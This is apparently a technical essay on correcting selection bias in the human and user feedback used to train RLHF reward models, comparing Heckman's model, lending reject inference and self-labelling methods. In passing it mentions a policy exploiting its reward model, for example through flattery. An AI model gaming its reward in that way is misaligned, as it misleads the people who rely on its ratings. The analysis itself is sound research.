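Suppose a response would please half its users, a fifth of all users rate it, and the correlation between satisfaction and willingness to rate is 0.5. About 78% of the ratings will be thumbs-up. If four-fifths of users rated it, the figure would be 57%. With a correlation of −0.5, where displeased users are more likely to rate it, the figures are 22% and 43%.

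### When labellers judge every draw

In the simplest version of RLHF, labellers judge every pair that the old policy draws. The selection error is then the randomness in the policy's sampling, and the outcome error is whatever makes labellers disagree about the same text. These errors are independent, so $\rho$ is zero and Heckman's method has nothing to correct.

Applying the correction anyway could do harm. In the one-feature example, the true reward is $x - x^2/4$ and the developer fits a straight line. Suppose half the pool is labelled responses from the old policy and half is unlabelled responses from a policy with a mean of 2. Labels get rarer as $x$ rises, so $\lambda$ rises with $x$ along a curve that bends upwards, while the true reward bends downwards. Least squares therefore gives $\lambda$ a coefficient of about −1.7 and compensates by raising the slope of the line from 1 to about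 1.7.

An analyst would take the negative coefficient as a sign of hidden selection, although there is none. The "corrected" line would overrate the new policy by about 3 points on average, compared with 1 point for the ordinary line. Heckman's method assumes that the outcome equation has the right form, but one of the main reasons to worry about a reward model is that its form may be wrong.

### What cancels in a comparison

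With user feedback, the correlation may well be nonzero. But RLHF depends only on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, and some selection effects cancel when one reward is subtracted from another.

Suppose a chat assistant shows a user two responses and asks which is better, and the user may ignore the question. The user's reward for response $i$ is $x_i\beta + \varepsilon_i$, and $u$ is the user's hidden readiness to answer. Heckman's formula then gives the average difference in reward among users who answer:

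$$\mathbb{E}[r_1 - r_0 \mid S=1] = (x_1 - x_0)\beta + \big(\mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon_1,u) - \mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon_0,u)\big)\,\lambda(z\gamma)$$

A user in a good mood may like both responses more and also be more likely to answer. If the mood changes how much the user likes each response by the same amount, the two covariances are equal and the bias is zero, however few people answer. The same is true of a user's general enthusiasm for the product, or of a topic that people enjoy discussing.

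An effect specific to one response doesn't cancel. Suppose one response contains code and the other only advice, and users answer mainly when the code worked for them. If readiness to answer has a covariance of 0.5 with their liking for the code and none with their liking for the advice, and 20% of users answer, the data will overstate the code's advantage by 0.70.

With thumbs ratings, users decide separately whether to rate each response, so each response has its own $\lambda$. The bias in the difference is $\rho\tau(\lambda_1 - \lambda_0)$, which vanishes when the two responses are equally likely to be rated. If 20% of users rate one response and 80% rate the other, a correlation of 0.5 shifts the difference by 0.525 in favour of the one rated less often.

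Heckman's model does not detect selection on confidence. Users may answer only when one response seems clearly better, whichever one it is. This exaggerates reward differences in both directions, as keeping only unanimous verdicts does. If the order of the responses is random, the positive and negative errors balance, and the estimated correlation is zero despite the bias.

Correcting for which users answer would still leave careless answers in the data. According to *Users as Annotators* (2025), users who compare responses have no obligation to judge consistently, and a platform can't test them with planted questions or make them judge the same pair twice.

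### Why the selection equation needs a variable of its own

If the same features appear in both equations, $\lambda$ is a function of features already in the outcome equation. Only the curvature of $\lambda$, which is slight, then distinguishes a selection effect from an ordinary effect of those features. As the labelling rate rises from 2% to 50%, $\lambda$ falls from 2.42 to 0.80, and a straight line between those two points is never off by more than about 0.06. With one feature spread evenly over that range, estimating the coefficient on $\lambda$ would take roughly 600 times as many labels as if $\lambda$ varied independently of the feature.

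The remedy is an exclusion restriction, which requires some variable in $z$ (an instrument) to affect whether a case gets a label but not what the label is. Mai and Wu (2023), in *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model*, warn that valid instruments are hard to identify. They cite a simulation in which ordinary least squares on the biased sample did better than Heckman-type methods that lacked a valid exclusion restriction. They propose learning from the data which features to leave out of the outcome equation. That would be hard to apply to a reward model, because almost anything in a response's text could affect how much people like it.

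The instrument matters even more with a neural network, because the network can represent the curve of $\lambda$ within its own outcome function. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tested this in simulations with a neural outcome model, a linear selection model and an error correlation of 0.9. The goal was to produce 90% prediction intervals for the kinds of cases that selection tends to exclude.

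| Method | Intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|
| Importance weighting with the true selection probabilities | 43.1% |
| Neural Heckman model with an instrument | 88.9% |
| Neural Heckman model without an instrument | 40.3% |

Heckman's correction worked in cases where perfect weights did not, but only with an instrument. Fitting the selection and outcome equations together required a special training schedule to stop the outcome network from absorbing the correction, and the two-step version was much more stable. The correction was also applied without an instrument to published benchmark results, which developers can choose whether to report. The estimated correlation reached its limit of 1 or −1 in 8 of 13 fits, an implausible result that suggests the correlation could not be determined from the data.

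### Where an instrument could come from

A reward model sees the whole prompt and response, so an instrument has to come from outside the text. The simplest source is a randomised request for feedback. Suppose 5% of users rate a response without being asked and 20% do so when a message asks them to, and suppose again that $\rho = 0.5$ and $\tau = 1$. Average satisfaction among raters will be 1.03 too high without the message and 0.70 too high with it. The developer sees the difference of 0.33 and knows from the rating rates that $\lambda$ changed by 0.66. Dividing 0.33 by 0.66 gives 0.5 for $\rho\tau$, which is enough to remove the bias from both groups.

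This assumes that the message doesn't change how users feel about the response. A pop-up that interrupts someone's work may well change that, and may also prompt people to click anything to make it go away. A small change in how visible the thumbs buttons are would be safer but would change the rating rate less. Either way, the correction relies heavily on the normal distribution, because the developer is extrapolating from the fifth of users who respond to the four-fifths who don't.

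Randomly routing users between model versions is of limited use for Heckman's correction. If users pick a version, those with harder problems may prefer one version, and the difficulty may also affect their ratings. Random assignment removes this link. But once the reward model has the text of a response, knowing which version wrote it usually doesn't help predict whether the user will click. A difference in speed would be an exception, but slow answers also annoy people, which can affect their ratings and so violates the exclusion restriction.

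A further possibility is to use paid raters who differ in how often they skip pairs, as researchers on bail use lenient and strict judges. Chen and colleagues set out what this requires. Decision-makers must differ in how often they allow a label, their assignment must be unrelated to hidden features of the case, and they must affect the recorded label only by deciding whether it exists. For two raters, A and B, their formula for the share of people who prefer the first response reduces to

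$$\frac{P(\text{judged, first preferred} \mid A) - P(\text{judged, first preferred} \mid B)}{P(\text{judged} \mid A) - P(\text{judged} \mid B)}$$

Suppose A judges 80% of similar pairs and prefers the first response in 65% of those judgements, while B judges 50% and prefers it in 70%. The formula gives (0.52 − 0.35) / (0.80 − 0.50), or 57%. This is the rate among the extra pairs A judges, which the formula uses as the rate for all pairs.

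This step needs the strong additional assumption that no hidden factor affects both the label and how differently the decision-makers behave. Confidence is likely to be such a factor, because the pairs that A judges and B skips are probably the difficult ones, on which opinion is more evenly divided. Without the assumption, the data only bound the answer. A's judgements show that the first response is preferred in at least 52% of pairs, and the share could be as high as 72% if it is also preferred in all the skipped pairs. Chen and colleagues derive bounds of this kind and train classifiers that are robust across the whole range.

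Raters also differ from judges because they choose which pairs to label and then supply the labels themselves, whereas a judge decides whether to release a defendant and the defendant decides whether to return to court. A difference in taste between raters would therefore look like an effect of selection. A developer could avoid this by having one person decide whether a pair is worth judging and another, chosen at random, judge it.

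### Precedents in ranking and domain generalisation

No published work appears to apply Heckman's model directly to feedback on language models. The closest precedent is in search ranking, where people can click only on results that an earlier ranking system showed them. In *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems*, Ovaisi, Ahsan and colleagues (2020) fitted a probit model to predict whether the system showed each document, then added the inverse Mills ratio to a linear model of clicks.

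They tested the method on a Yahoo dataset in which experts had rated each document's relevance to a query. They trained a ranker on 1% of the queries, used it to rank the documents for the rest, and simulated clicks on relevant documents above a cut-off, which ranged from 1 to 30 results. In some runs, clicks also became rarer further down the list. Heckman's correction beat the standard propensity-weighted ranker when this position effect was absent, mild or moderate, but did worse when it was strong. The weighted ranker corrects for position but can't account for documents that had no chance of a click.

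Hidden selection probably doesn't explain this success. The ranker that chose which documents to show used the same features as the correction, so no hidden factor linked whether a document was shown to whether it was relevant. The setup also lacked an exclusion restriction. The method keeps the inverse Mills ratio in the final score, whereas Heckman's model would drop it when predicting for all documents. The ratio may therefore have helped by adding a curved feature to a linear model. In the straight-line example, keeping the ratio in the score bends the line so that it peaks close to 2, where the true reward peaks. That benefit would be accidental. A large neural reward model already has many curved features, so it would probably gain little from another.

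Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Generalization via Heckman-Type Selection Models*, study domain generalisation, the problem of building models that work on data sources absent from their training set. They treat each source as a non-random sample from one underlying population, with selection that can depend on both features and outcome. They estimate each source's selection probabilities along with the outcome, and their versions cover continuous, yes-or-no and multiple-choice outcomes. In their experiments, the method did well against other domain-generalisation methods.

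Batches of feedback from different groups of users could serve as these sources. Successive policies fit the framework less well. Kahng and colleagues aim for low error over the underlying population, but training pushes a policy towards the highest-scoring responses, which may be a tiny part of any such population.

### Separating satisfaction from willingness to copy

Wang and colleagues propose ImplicitRM, a method designed for language models, which learns from user actions such as copying a response. It divides responses into four groups by whether the user was satisfied and whether the user was inclined to act. Copying appears in the logs only when the user was both satisfied and inclined to act, so the other three groups look identical.

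One network estimates the probability $p$ that the user was satisfied, and another estimates the probability $t$ that the user was inclined to act. If a user didn't copy a response, the probability that the user was satisfied anyway is

$$w = \frac{p(1-t)}{1-pt}$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $t = 0.2$, that is 44%. A copied response has $w = 1$. The satisfaction network then minimises

$$-\big[w\log p + (1-w)\log(1-p)\big]$$

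averaged over all responses. The other network minimises the same expression with $p$ and $t$ exchanged. Training alternates between updating the weights and updating the networks.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets. They converted the datasets' quality or safety scores into yes-or-no preferences and simulated the copying. They compared the method with others that weight by estimated propensities and with positive-unlabelled learning, which allows for hidden positives among the unlabelled cases but usually assumes that these are equally common everywhere. The table gives $R^2$, the share of variation in the true preferences that each model predicts.

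| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every uncopied response as disliked | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Doubly robust | 0.103 | 0.231 | 0.501 |
| Stabilised doubly robust | 0.179 | 0.365 | 0.695 |
| Positive-unlabelled learning (NNPU) | 0.279 | 0.467 | 0.647 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

ImplicitRM also produced safer policies. After Qwen2.5-7B was trained with it for 20 steps of reinforcement learning, a model judge rated 92.6% of the policy's responses to the HarmBench attack prompts as safe, compared with 83.8% when the reward model treated uncopied responses as disliked.

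These results don't show that the method can tell satisfaction from willingness to act. Its theory assumes that the two are independent given the prompt and response, so the chance of a copy is $p \times t$. Only this product can be estimated from the data, and it doesn't determine either factor. Swapping the two networks leaves the training objective unchanged, and both have the same architecture and use the same text embedding, so nothing built into the method determines which one learns satisfaction. Wang and colleagues prove that the objective is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct, but calculating those correctly requires knowing $p$ and $t$.

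Even if the developer randomly varied how visible the copy button is, estimating satisfaction would require a further assumption, just as Heckman's model relies on a normal distribution. The experiment would give two copying rates for each kind of response, but there would be three unknowns: satisfaction and the willingness to copy with each version of the button.

The simulated data used to test ImplicitRM did not include the selection bias it is supposed to remove. Users' willingness to copy a response depended only on whether the response was good, and the team then hid positive responses at random to reach a chosen copying rate. Satisfied users therefore copied every kind of response equally often, including factual answers and friendly conversation, which is the assumption behind standard positive-unlabelled learning.

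In that setting, even the simplest method should rank responses correctly given enough data, because it learns the true probabilities multiplied by a constant. Its low $R^2$ may be largely due to the wrong scale. The safer policies suggest that scale isn't the whole explanation, but they come from the same kind of simulated feedback. Freezing the willingness network lowered $R^2$ on HelpSteer from 0.311 to 0.219, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that willingness varies. But a frozen, untrained network gives arbitrary estimates, so a fairer comparison would use one constant rate for all responses.

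### Using prior knowledge of how people rate

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback for Large Language Model Quality*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) want to use thumbs ratings to estimate what share of an assistant's responses are satisfactory, although few users leave ratings and displeased users leave them more often. Within a topic, let $q$ be the share of satisfactory responses, and let $r_+$ and $r_-$ be the rates at which pleased and displeased users leave ratings. The logs give the thumbs-up rate, $q\,r_+$, and the thumbs-down rate, $(1-q)\,r_-$. As they put it, that leaves two equations in three unknowns, so the logs alone don't determine $q$.

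Their solution is Bayesian. They group prompts by topic, estimate the three quantities for each topic while sharing information across topics, and average $q$ over topics, weighted by how common each topic is. They supply the missing information with priors, which are probability distributions over plausible values, chosen before seeing the data. One prior puts $r_+$ at around 7%, and another puts $r_-$ at around 2.5 times $r_+$. Both allow considerable variation, and the prior on quality is weak.

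To test the estimator, they took 20,000 responses from UltraFeedback, counted those with a GPT-4 score of at least 7 out of 10 as satisfactory, and simulated user ratings. They dropped about half the responses because the clustering method couldn't assign them to a topic. Among the remaining 10,232, the true share of satisfactory responses was 62.5%. The table gives the error in percentage points as they raised the limit on how much more often displeased users could leave ratings than pleased ones.

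| Greatest ratio of displeased to pleased rating rates | Plain average | Inverse-probability weighting | Bayesian, weak priors | Bayesian, informative priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 10.9 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 24.1 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 33.0 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 35.9 | 12.9 |

With informative priors, the error stayed between 4 and 13 points. In 50 further simulations at a ratio of 10, every 95% interval contained the true value, but the intervals were typically about 40 points wide. The informative priors were the worst choice when there was no hidden selection (first row), because they encode a bias that wasn't there.

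The priors matched the simulator well. The simulator drew $r_+$, the rate at which pleased users leave a rating, uniformly from 2% to 12%, and Morandi and Viswanathan centred their prior on the average, 7%. In a real product nobody knows $r_+$, and the estimated share of satisfactory responses depends heavily on it. If 5% of responses get a thumbs-up, about 71% of responses are satisfactory when pleased users rate 7% of the time, but only half are when they rate 10% of the time.

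Morandi and Viswanathan recommend setting the priors from the observed counts by assuming that half of all responses are satisfactory. If 5% of responses get a thumbs-up and 10% a thumbs-down, the priors are centred on 10% for $r_+$ and 20% for $r_-$. They argue that this isn't circular, because the priors are wide enough to absorb a wrong guess. But whatever the counts are, the only quality that fits them at those central values is 50%. Differences between topics may move the estimate somewhat, but the method will pull it towards the 50% that the developer assumed. Paid raters could provide the missing information directly by labelling a small random sample of responses, which Morandi and Viswanathan suggest as a check.

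The estimator measures a system's average quality and doesn't give a reward for each response. It also groups by prompt, so all responses to one prompt get the same correction. That correction would cancel in any comparison between those responses, so a policy trained on the corrected scores would favour the same responses as before.

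## What does reject inference in lending teach?

Reject inference is a set of methods lenders use to fill in the unknown outcomes of rejected applicants, usually by guessing them, so that they can build the next credit score from all applicants. For a reward model, the labelled pairs from the old policy correspond to accepted applicants, and the new policy's unlabelled outputs correspond to rejected ones. A developer can generate as many of these outputs as needed, so a method that learned from them without labels would be very useful.

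### How lenders fill in the missing outcomes

The simplest method labels every rejected applicant as bad, meaning a defaulter. In hard cutoff, a slightly more careful method, the lender trains a scorecard on accepted applicants, uses it to score the rejected ones, and labels as bad only those whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold.

Parcelling groups applicants with similar scores into bands and allows for rejected applicants being worse risks than they look. If 10% of accepted applicants in a band defaulted, the lender might assume that 15% of the rejected applicants in that band would have defaulted, and label a random 15% of them bad.

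Reweighting, which lenders also call augmentation, is importance weighting with estimated acceptance probabilities. It adds no labels, but gives some accepted applicants more weight. In an example from *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Mancisidor, Kampffmeyer and colleagues, 2019), the bank rejects 80% of applicants of a certain type, so each accepted applicant of that type counts 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 times.

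Self-learning adds labels gradually. The lender trains a scorecard on accepted applicants, scores the rejected ones, labels only those with the most extreme scores, adds them to the training data and retrains. It repeats this until no confident predictions remain. Mistakes in one round can become training data for the next. Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019) point out in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* that self-learning assumes labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution, whereas banks deliberately separate them with a scorecard.

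### Training a model on its own guesses

A further variant, fuzzy parcelling, adds each rejected applicant to the data twice, once as a defaulter and once as a repayer. The weights are the probabilities $\hat p$ and $1-\hat p$ that the current scorecard predicts. If the scorecard is a logistic regression, this changes nothing. While the lender refits the scorecard, a rejected applicant with features $x$ pulls on its parameters with a force of

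$$\hat p\,(1-p_\theta)\,x - (1-\hat p)\,p_\theta\,x = (\hat p - p_\theta)\,x$$

where $p_\theta$ is the new prediction. The force is zero when the new prediction equals the old one. The accepted applicants exert no net force there either, because the old scorecard already fitted them as well as it could. The new scorecard is therefore identical to the old one, however many rejected applicants the lender adds.

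The same holds for a reward model that assigns its own Bradley–Terry probabilities to the new policy's pairs. Labeling the higher-scoring response as the winner is worse. In the one-feature example, where the true reward peaks at $x = 2$, a Bradley–Terry line fitted to human choices about the old responses has a slope of about 0.9. Suppose the developer adds an equal number of pairs from the new policy and uses the line to pick each winner. The response with the larger $x$ wins every time, without the disagreement found among people, so the refitted slope rises to about 1.7. With the same KL penalty, the policy would then move nearly twice as far toward more detail, even though more detail stops helping at $x = 2$.

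Pseudo-labels, which come from a model rather than a person, can therefore correct a model's errors only if they add something that its own scores don't contain. The methods below differ mainly in what they add.

### Three decades of doubt

In *Can Reject Inference Ever Work?* (1993), the statisticians David Hand and William Henley argued that records of accepted applicants can't by themselves reveal how rejected ones would have repaid, so any method needs an extra assumption or outside information. Mancisidor and colleagues describe some of the difficulties. The lender must still have data on every characteristic the old scorecard used, some methods assume a particular distribution for defaulters and repayers, and credit bureau data on rejected applicants may be unavailable or too expensive.

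John Banasik and Jonathan Crook could test the methods directly because they knew the outcomes for both 8,168 accepted and 4,040 rejected applicants. According to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), their 2004 study found that the assumption behind the correction holds only under narrow conditions. Mancisidor and colleagues reviewed the field and found mixed results for Heckman's model and no study in which reweighting had significantly improved a scorecard. One comparison of several methods, using 56,016 accepted and 142,571 rejected applicants, found that none improved performance.

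Most of these studies used logistic regression, which needs no correction if labels are missing at random and the model has the right form, so there may have been little bias to remove.

*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) adds to the doubts by revisiting 9,780 applications to a German bank. The bank accepted 4,000 of them, and 169 of those defaulted. The paper's author had co-written an earlier one that applied a correction for hidden selection to the same data, but the new paper concludes that the data don't identify the hidden selection. It also cites Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), who found that when lenders retrain repeatedly with reject inference, accuracy can rise while recall, the share of actual defaulters that the scorecard catches, collapses. With a default rate of 4%, a scorecard that predicts that everyone will repay is 96% accurate but catches no defaulters.

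Reward models are easier to correct than scorecards in one respect, because their input is the full text of a response, whichever policy wrote it. *Hidden Tails* (2026), which uses LendingClub's 2012 records of 53,367 loans and 337,277 rejections, warns that the two groups' records aren't equivalent. For example, LendingClub's credit department may have reduced the amount recorded for a loan, while the amount recorded for a rejection is whatever the applicant requested.

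### Bias-aware self-learning

Kozodoi and colleagues designed a version of self-learning that tries to limit the spread of errors. It has four stages:

1. **Filter.** An isolation forest, an algorithm that measures how easily a case can be separated from the rest, compares rejected applicants with accepted ones. The lender drops the most unusual, because predictions about them are unreliable, and the most similar, because they add little information.
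2. **Label.** A logistic regression scores a random sample of the remaining applicants. The lender labels only those with extreme scores, and labels more of them bad than good, since rejected applicants probably default more often.
3. **Train.** A stronger model made of many decision trees (XGBoost) learns from the accepted and newly labelled applicants together.
4. **Stop.** The lender repeats the labelling and training until the scorecard's estimated performance on accepted and rejected applicants together stops improving.

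The labeller is a deliberately weak model, logistic regression. Kozodoi and colleagues argue that it gives better-calibrated probabilities than XGBoost and is less likely to overfit the accepted applicants. It can also extrapolate beyond the range of the accepted data, which decision trees can't do.

They tested the method on small loans that Monedo, a financial technology company, made in Spain. The data had 2,409 features and covered 39,579 accepted applications, 18,047 rejected ones and another 1,967 that Monedo had approved at random. A loan counted as bad if the borrower was behind on payments for at least three months in a row. Of the accepted loans, 39% were bad, compared with 66% of those approved at random.

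The table gives results on the random sample. AUC is the chance that a scorecard rates a random bad loan as riskier than a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column is the average bad rate if the lender accepted the 20% to 40% of applicants who looked safest.

| Method | AUC | Bad rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Label all rejected applicants bad | .6676 | 31.4% |
| Bias-removing autoencoder | .7304 | 30.6% |
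| Bivariate probit | .7444 | 30.2% |
| Labels from credit bureau scores | .7978 | 25.1% |
| Ignore rejected applicants | .7984 | 23.9% |
| Hard cutoff | .8033 | 24.6% |
| Two-step Heckman model | .8034 | 23.8% |
| Parcelling | .8038 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | .8040 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | .8166 | 22.1% |

Bias-aware self-learning ranked first, but it raised the AUC by only .018 over ignoring rejected applicants. The next four methods each raised it by less than .006. With 1,967 test loans, an AUC near .8 is uncertain by about .01. Comparing methods on the same loans is more precise, but the smallest differences in the table are probably due to chance. Kozodoi and colleagues report that their method outperformed every other by a statistically significant margin on both measures, in tests based on 100 trials that all resampled these same loans.

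The choice of underlying model mattered more than the correction. Bivariate probit and the two-step Heckman model both correct for hidden selection, but the two-step model predicts defaults with XGBoost. Its AUC was .059 higher than bivariate probit's, about three times the gain from bias-aware self-learning.

Labelling every rejected applicant bad performed worst, even though most of those labels were probably right. Monedo had historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If the bad rates above applied throughout, between 73% and 84% of rejected applicants would have been bad. But a scorecard trained on these labels partly learns to copy the old accept-or-reject decision. Similarly, if a developer labelled every new response as worse than every old one, a reward model would learn to recognise which policy wrote a response.

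### When Heckman's model wins

Kozodoi and colleagues also simulated a lender that repeatedly accepts applicants, observes who repays and retrains its scorecard. Because they knew every applicant's outcome, they could compare that scorecard with one trained on all applicants. Selection bias raised the bad rate among accepted applicants by about 6 percentage points on average, and bias-aware self-learning removed about a quarter of that increase.

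Kozodoi and colleagues then introduced hidden selection. Each applicant had three features, but the scorecard used only two. Simulated staff overrode some of its decisions and turned away applicants with the lowest values of the third feature. Heckman's model beat bias-aware self-learning only when staff overrode more than 20% of decisions. With no overrides, it predicted very poorly. Kozodoi and colleagues attribute this to a high correlation between acceptance and repayment when the scorecard is accurate.

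When labellers judge every pair that the old policy draws, there are no overrides, and Heckman's model did worst in the simulation under that condition. Thumbs ratings are more like the simulated cases with many overrides, but a developer can't observe how strong the hidden selection is.

### What happens to the filter and the weak labeller in RLHF

When Kozodoi and colleagues tested the stages separately, the filter contributed most of the improvement. It works because a bank can ignore its most unusual applicants. In RLHF, however, the optimizer moves the policy towards the outputs that differ most from the training data. Suppose a developer in the one-feature example keeps only responses with $x$ below 2, where 98% of the old policy's responses lie. Once the policy's mean has reached 4, the filter discards about 98% of the policy's responses. A looser filter would keep more of them, but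 the model labelling them would be wrong in that region.

The weak labeller is also better suited to lending. Extrapolating with a simple model is reasonable if risk keeps rising in the same direction, as it probably does with the number of missed payments. The straight line in the example is also a simple model, but its extrapolation fails.

The third thing that helped was knowing that rejected applicants are riskier on the whole. Developers don't know anything that definite about a new policy's outputs. These outputs are usually better than the old ones early in training and may be worse later, but developers don't know when the change occurs.

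### Pseudo-labels for a new policy's outputs

Lang, Huang and Li (2024) applied self-labelling to RLHF in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*. They first trained a reward model and a policy in the usual way, starting from LLaMA-7B. The trained policy then generated ten responses to each prompt, and a smaller language model grouped responses that meant the same thing. If the largest group contained at least half of the responses, they made a training pair with the highest-scoring response in that group as the winner and a random response from outside it as the loser. They retrained the reward model on both the human and synthetic pairs, then trained a new policy from the original starting point.

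The extra information is an assumption that the answer a policy gives most often is the best one. This is plausible for factual questions, where mistakes tend to differ from one another, but much less so for a policy that has learned to exploit a reward model, because the exploit may be what it writes most often. Choosing the highest-scoring response within the largest group then adds the reward model's error. The winners also averaged 510 characters against the losers' 449, so training on these pairs may have made the reward model favour longer responses.

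Lang and colleagues compared several ways to make the synthetic pairs. They checked the labels against a simulated annotator built from other language models and measured how often the final policy's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003.

| How the winner was chosen | Labels that matched the annotator | Final policy's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| The policy compares two responses | 52% | 46.0% |
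| The reward model scores two responses | 56% | 48.9% |
| Largest group, all prompts | 55% | 48.7% |
| Largest group, confident prompts only | 59% | 50.2% |

Even the best method's labels disagreed with the annotator's about four times in ten, while guessing would disagree half the time. Filtering by confidence raised accuracy but tended to remove open-ended prompts, for which developers most need a learned reward model. For example, the filter rejected a request to describe the reign of Charles II and accepted one for synonyms of "tenacious".

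Ordinary PPO had a win rate of 46.8%. With human data and human judges, its win rate was 55.1%, compared with 57.4% for the new method. With 805 test prompts, each figure is uncertain by nearly 2 points. Lang and colleagues also took the PPO results from an earlier paper instead of running PPO again, so differences between the two training runs could account for some of the gain.

Ackermann and colleagues tried to replicate the pseudo-label method, writing their own code because they found no public version, although the original paper links to one. On summaries, the Pythia 1B policy trained with pseudo-labels won 57.1% of comparisons with the reference answers, against 62.9% for PPO. These are averages of three runs, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points for the pseudo-label method. With Qwen 2.5 1.5B, pseudo-labels scored 72.8% and PPO 80.5%. On the chat task, pseudo-labels did slightly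 better than PPO with Pythia (23.6% against 21.3%) and worse with Qwen (60.8% against 66.1%). The summary experiments favoured PPO, which trained on 300,000 samples, while the pseudo-label method trained on only 200,000. The replication therefore gives little reason to think that pseudo-labels help, but it doesn't establish that they do harm.

Lang and colleagues also tried a version without pseudo-labels, which raised the win rate from 46.8% to 49.1%. This version treats two responses to the same prompt as two views of the same thing and trains the reward model to keep what they have in common. That is a strange goal for a model meant to distinguish such responses, and only the human comparisons counteract it.

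### Adding the policy's hidden states

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent method, R2M, which gives the reward model the policy's hidden states as extra input. These are the lists of numbers the policy computes internally as it processes a text. They found that responses with similar hidden states tend to have similar preference labels and reward scores. An added layer combines the hidden states with the reward model's own representation of the response.

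After each policy update, R2M retrains this layer and the part of the reward model that outputs the score, and keeps the rest fixed. It builds the training pairs from the reward model's own scores, with the highest-scoring response to each prompt as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser. A second term in the loss pushes one response to each prompt to score clearly above the others.

The table compares R2M with RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. The chat columns give length-adjusted win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, and the last column gives unadjusted win rates.

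| Method | Chat, Llama 3 8B | Chat, Qwen 2.5 3B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO with a fixed reward model | 28.4% | 21.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-labelling without hidden states | 31.0% | 23.2% | 66.9% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 24.8% | 81.6% |

The middle row is the closest of these experiments to plain self-learning. It improved results slightly on chat and made them considerably worse on summaries. Adding hidden states gave better results than the fixed reward model in every column. When Huang, Xia and colleagues replaced the hidden states with random noise in the Llama chat experiment, the win rate dropped from 34.5% to 25.4%, so the hidden states contain useful information.

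It is less clear whether R2M corrects selection bias. With the self-labelled pairs removed and only the second loss term kept, it still scored 31.5%, which preserves about half of its improvement over RLOO. The reward model's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with the Qwen policy and 78.6% with the Llama policy, but this was measured on UltraFeedback's test set, whose responses came from other language models. Huang, Xia and colleagues don't report how accurately the reward model ranked the trained policy's own responses.

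Hidden states also contain no new human judgement, because the policy computes them from the same prompt and response that the reward model already reads. They may describe the text in a way that makes people's preferences easier to learn, and so improve extrapolation. But if labellers have never seen a certain kind of flattery, hidden states can't show whether the labellers would like it.

### Making old and new outputs look alike

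*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) presents DIAL, a method that trains a reward model without pseudo-labels, using labelled pairs from one source and unlabelled text from another. A second output, the critic, learns to tell which source a text came from using the reward model's internal representation, while the rest of the network learns to make the two sources indistinguishable. This is meant to remove information about the source from the representation while keeping information about what makes an answer good.

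They tested this with a 2-billion-parameter model on four kinds of transfer:

| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Measure | Without DIAL | With DIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English answers | Korean, Thai and Chinese translations | Accuracy | .621 | .661 |
| Formally rewritten posts | Original internet posts | Accuracy | .671 | .703 |
| 10 safety examples | 130,000 safety examples | Accuracy | .845 | .920 |
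| Parts of student essays | Whole essays | Rank correlation | .508 | .556 |

On legal questions in Korean, DIAL reached an accuracy of .68, close to the .69 of a reward model trained on labelled Korean answers. On whole essays, it remained far below the .855 that training on labelled essays gave.

Wu and Choudhury also used DIAL during PPO. After each pass over the prompts, they sampled responses from the current policy and adapted the reward model to them without labels. The task was to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous and refuse dangerous ones, so they could check the true reward directly. Across three runs, the policy improved faster and did better on held-out prompts than with a fixed reward model. This directly tests adaptation to a changing policy, but the task has only two kinds of correct behaviour, complying and refusing.

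Their theoretical guarantee limits the error on the new source to the error on the old one plus a multiple of the distance between the two sources. They state the condition that the reward model's score changes gradually as the text changes, but people's preferences would have to change gradually too. For example, a correct answer and a copy with one fatal mistake are almost the same text, so such a reward model gives them almost the same score, but people would rank them very differently against a third answer.

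Matching two distributions also doesn't determine which new responses correspond to which old ones. In the one-feature example, the old responses centre on 0 and the new ones on 4. Subtracting 4 from each new response makes the distributions identical, and so does subtracting each new response from 4. A line that scores larger values higher would rank 99.8% of new pairs wrongly in the first case and 99.8% correctly in the second. The unlabelled data fit both mappings equally well. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge this kind of failure and recommend more varied target data.

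With translations, the two sources contain equally good answers, so matching their representations makes sense. But a new policy is supposed to write better answers than the old one. If DIAL made the representations of the two policies' answers fully identical, the reward model would give both policies the same average score, even if the new one were much better or worse.

### Testing pays more than correcting

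In lending, the largest gains came from measuring a scorecard's performance correctly. In Kozodoi and colleagues' simulation, tests on accepted applicants put the share of future loans that would go bad at 1.4%, but the true figure was 20.95%. The group's 2019 paper compared scorecards with different settings and found a rank correlation of only 0.0132 between their AUC on accepted applicants and on a random sample. Choosing the scorecard that did best on accepted applicants was therefore no better than choosing at random.

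Kozodoi and colleagues' remedy is to include rejected applicants in the test. They draw a random outcome for each one, using the default probability that an existing scorecard predicts, then calculate the new scorecard's performance. They repeat this many times and average the results. On Monedo's data, the typical error in the estimated AUC dropped from .123 to .011, and the error in the estimated bad rate dropped from 3.6 points to 1.3.

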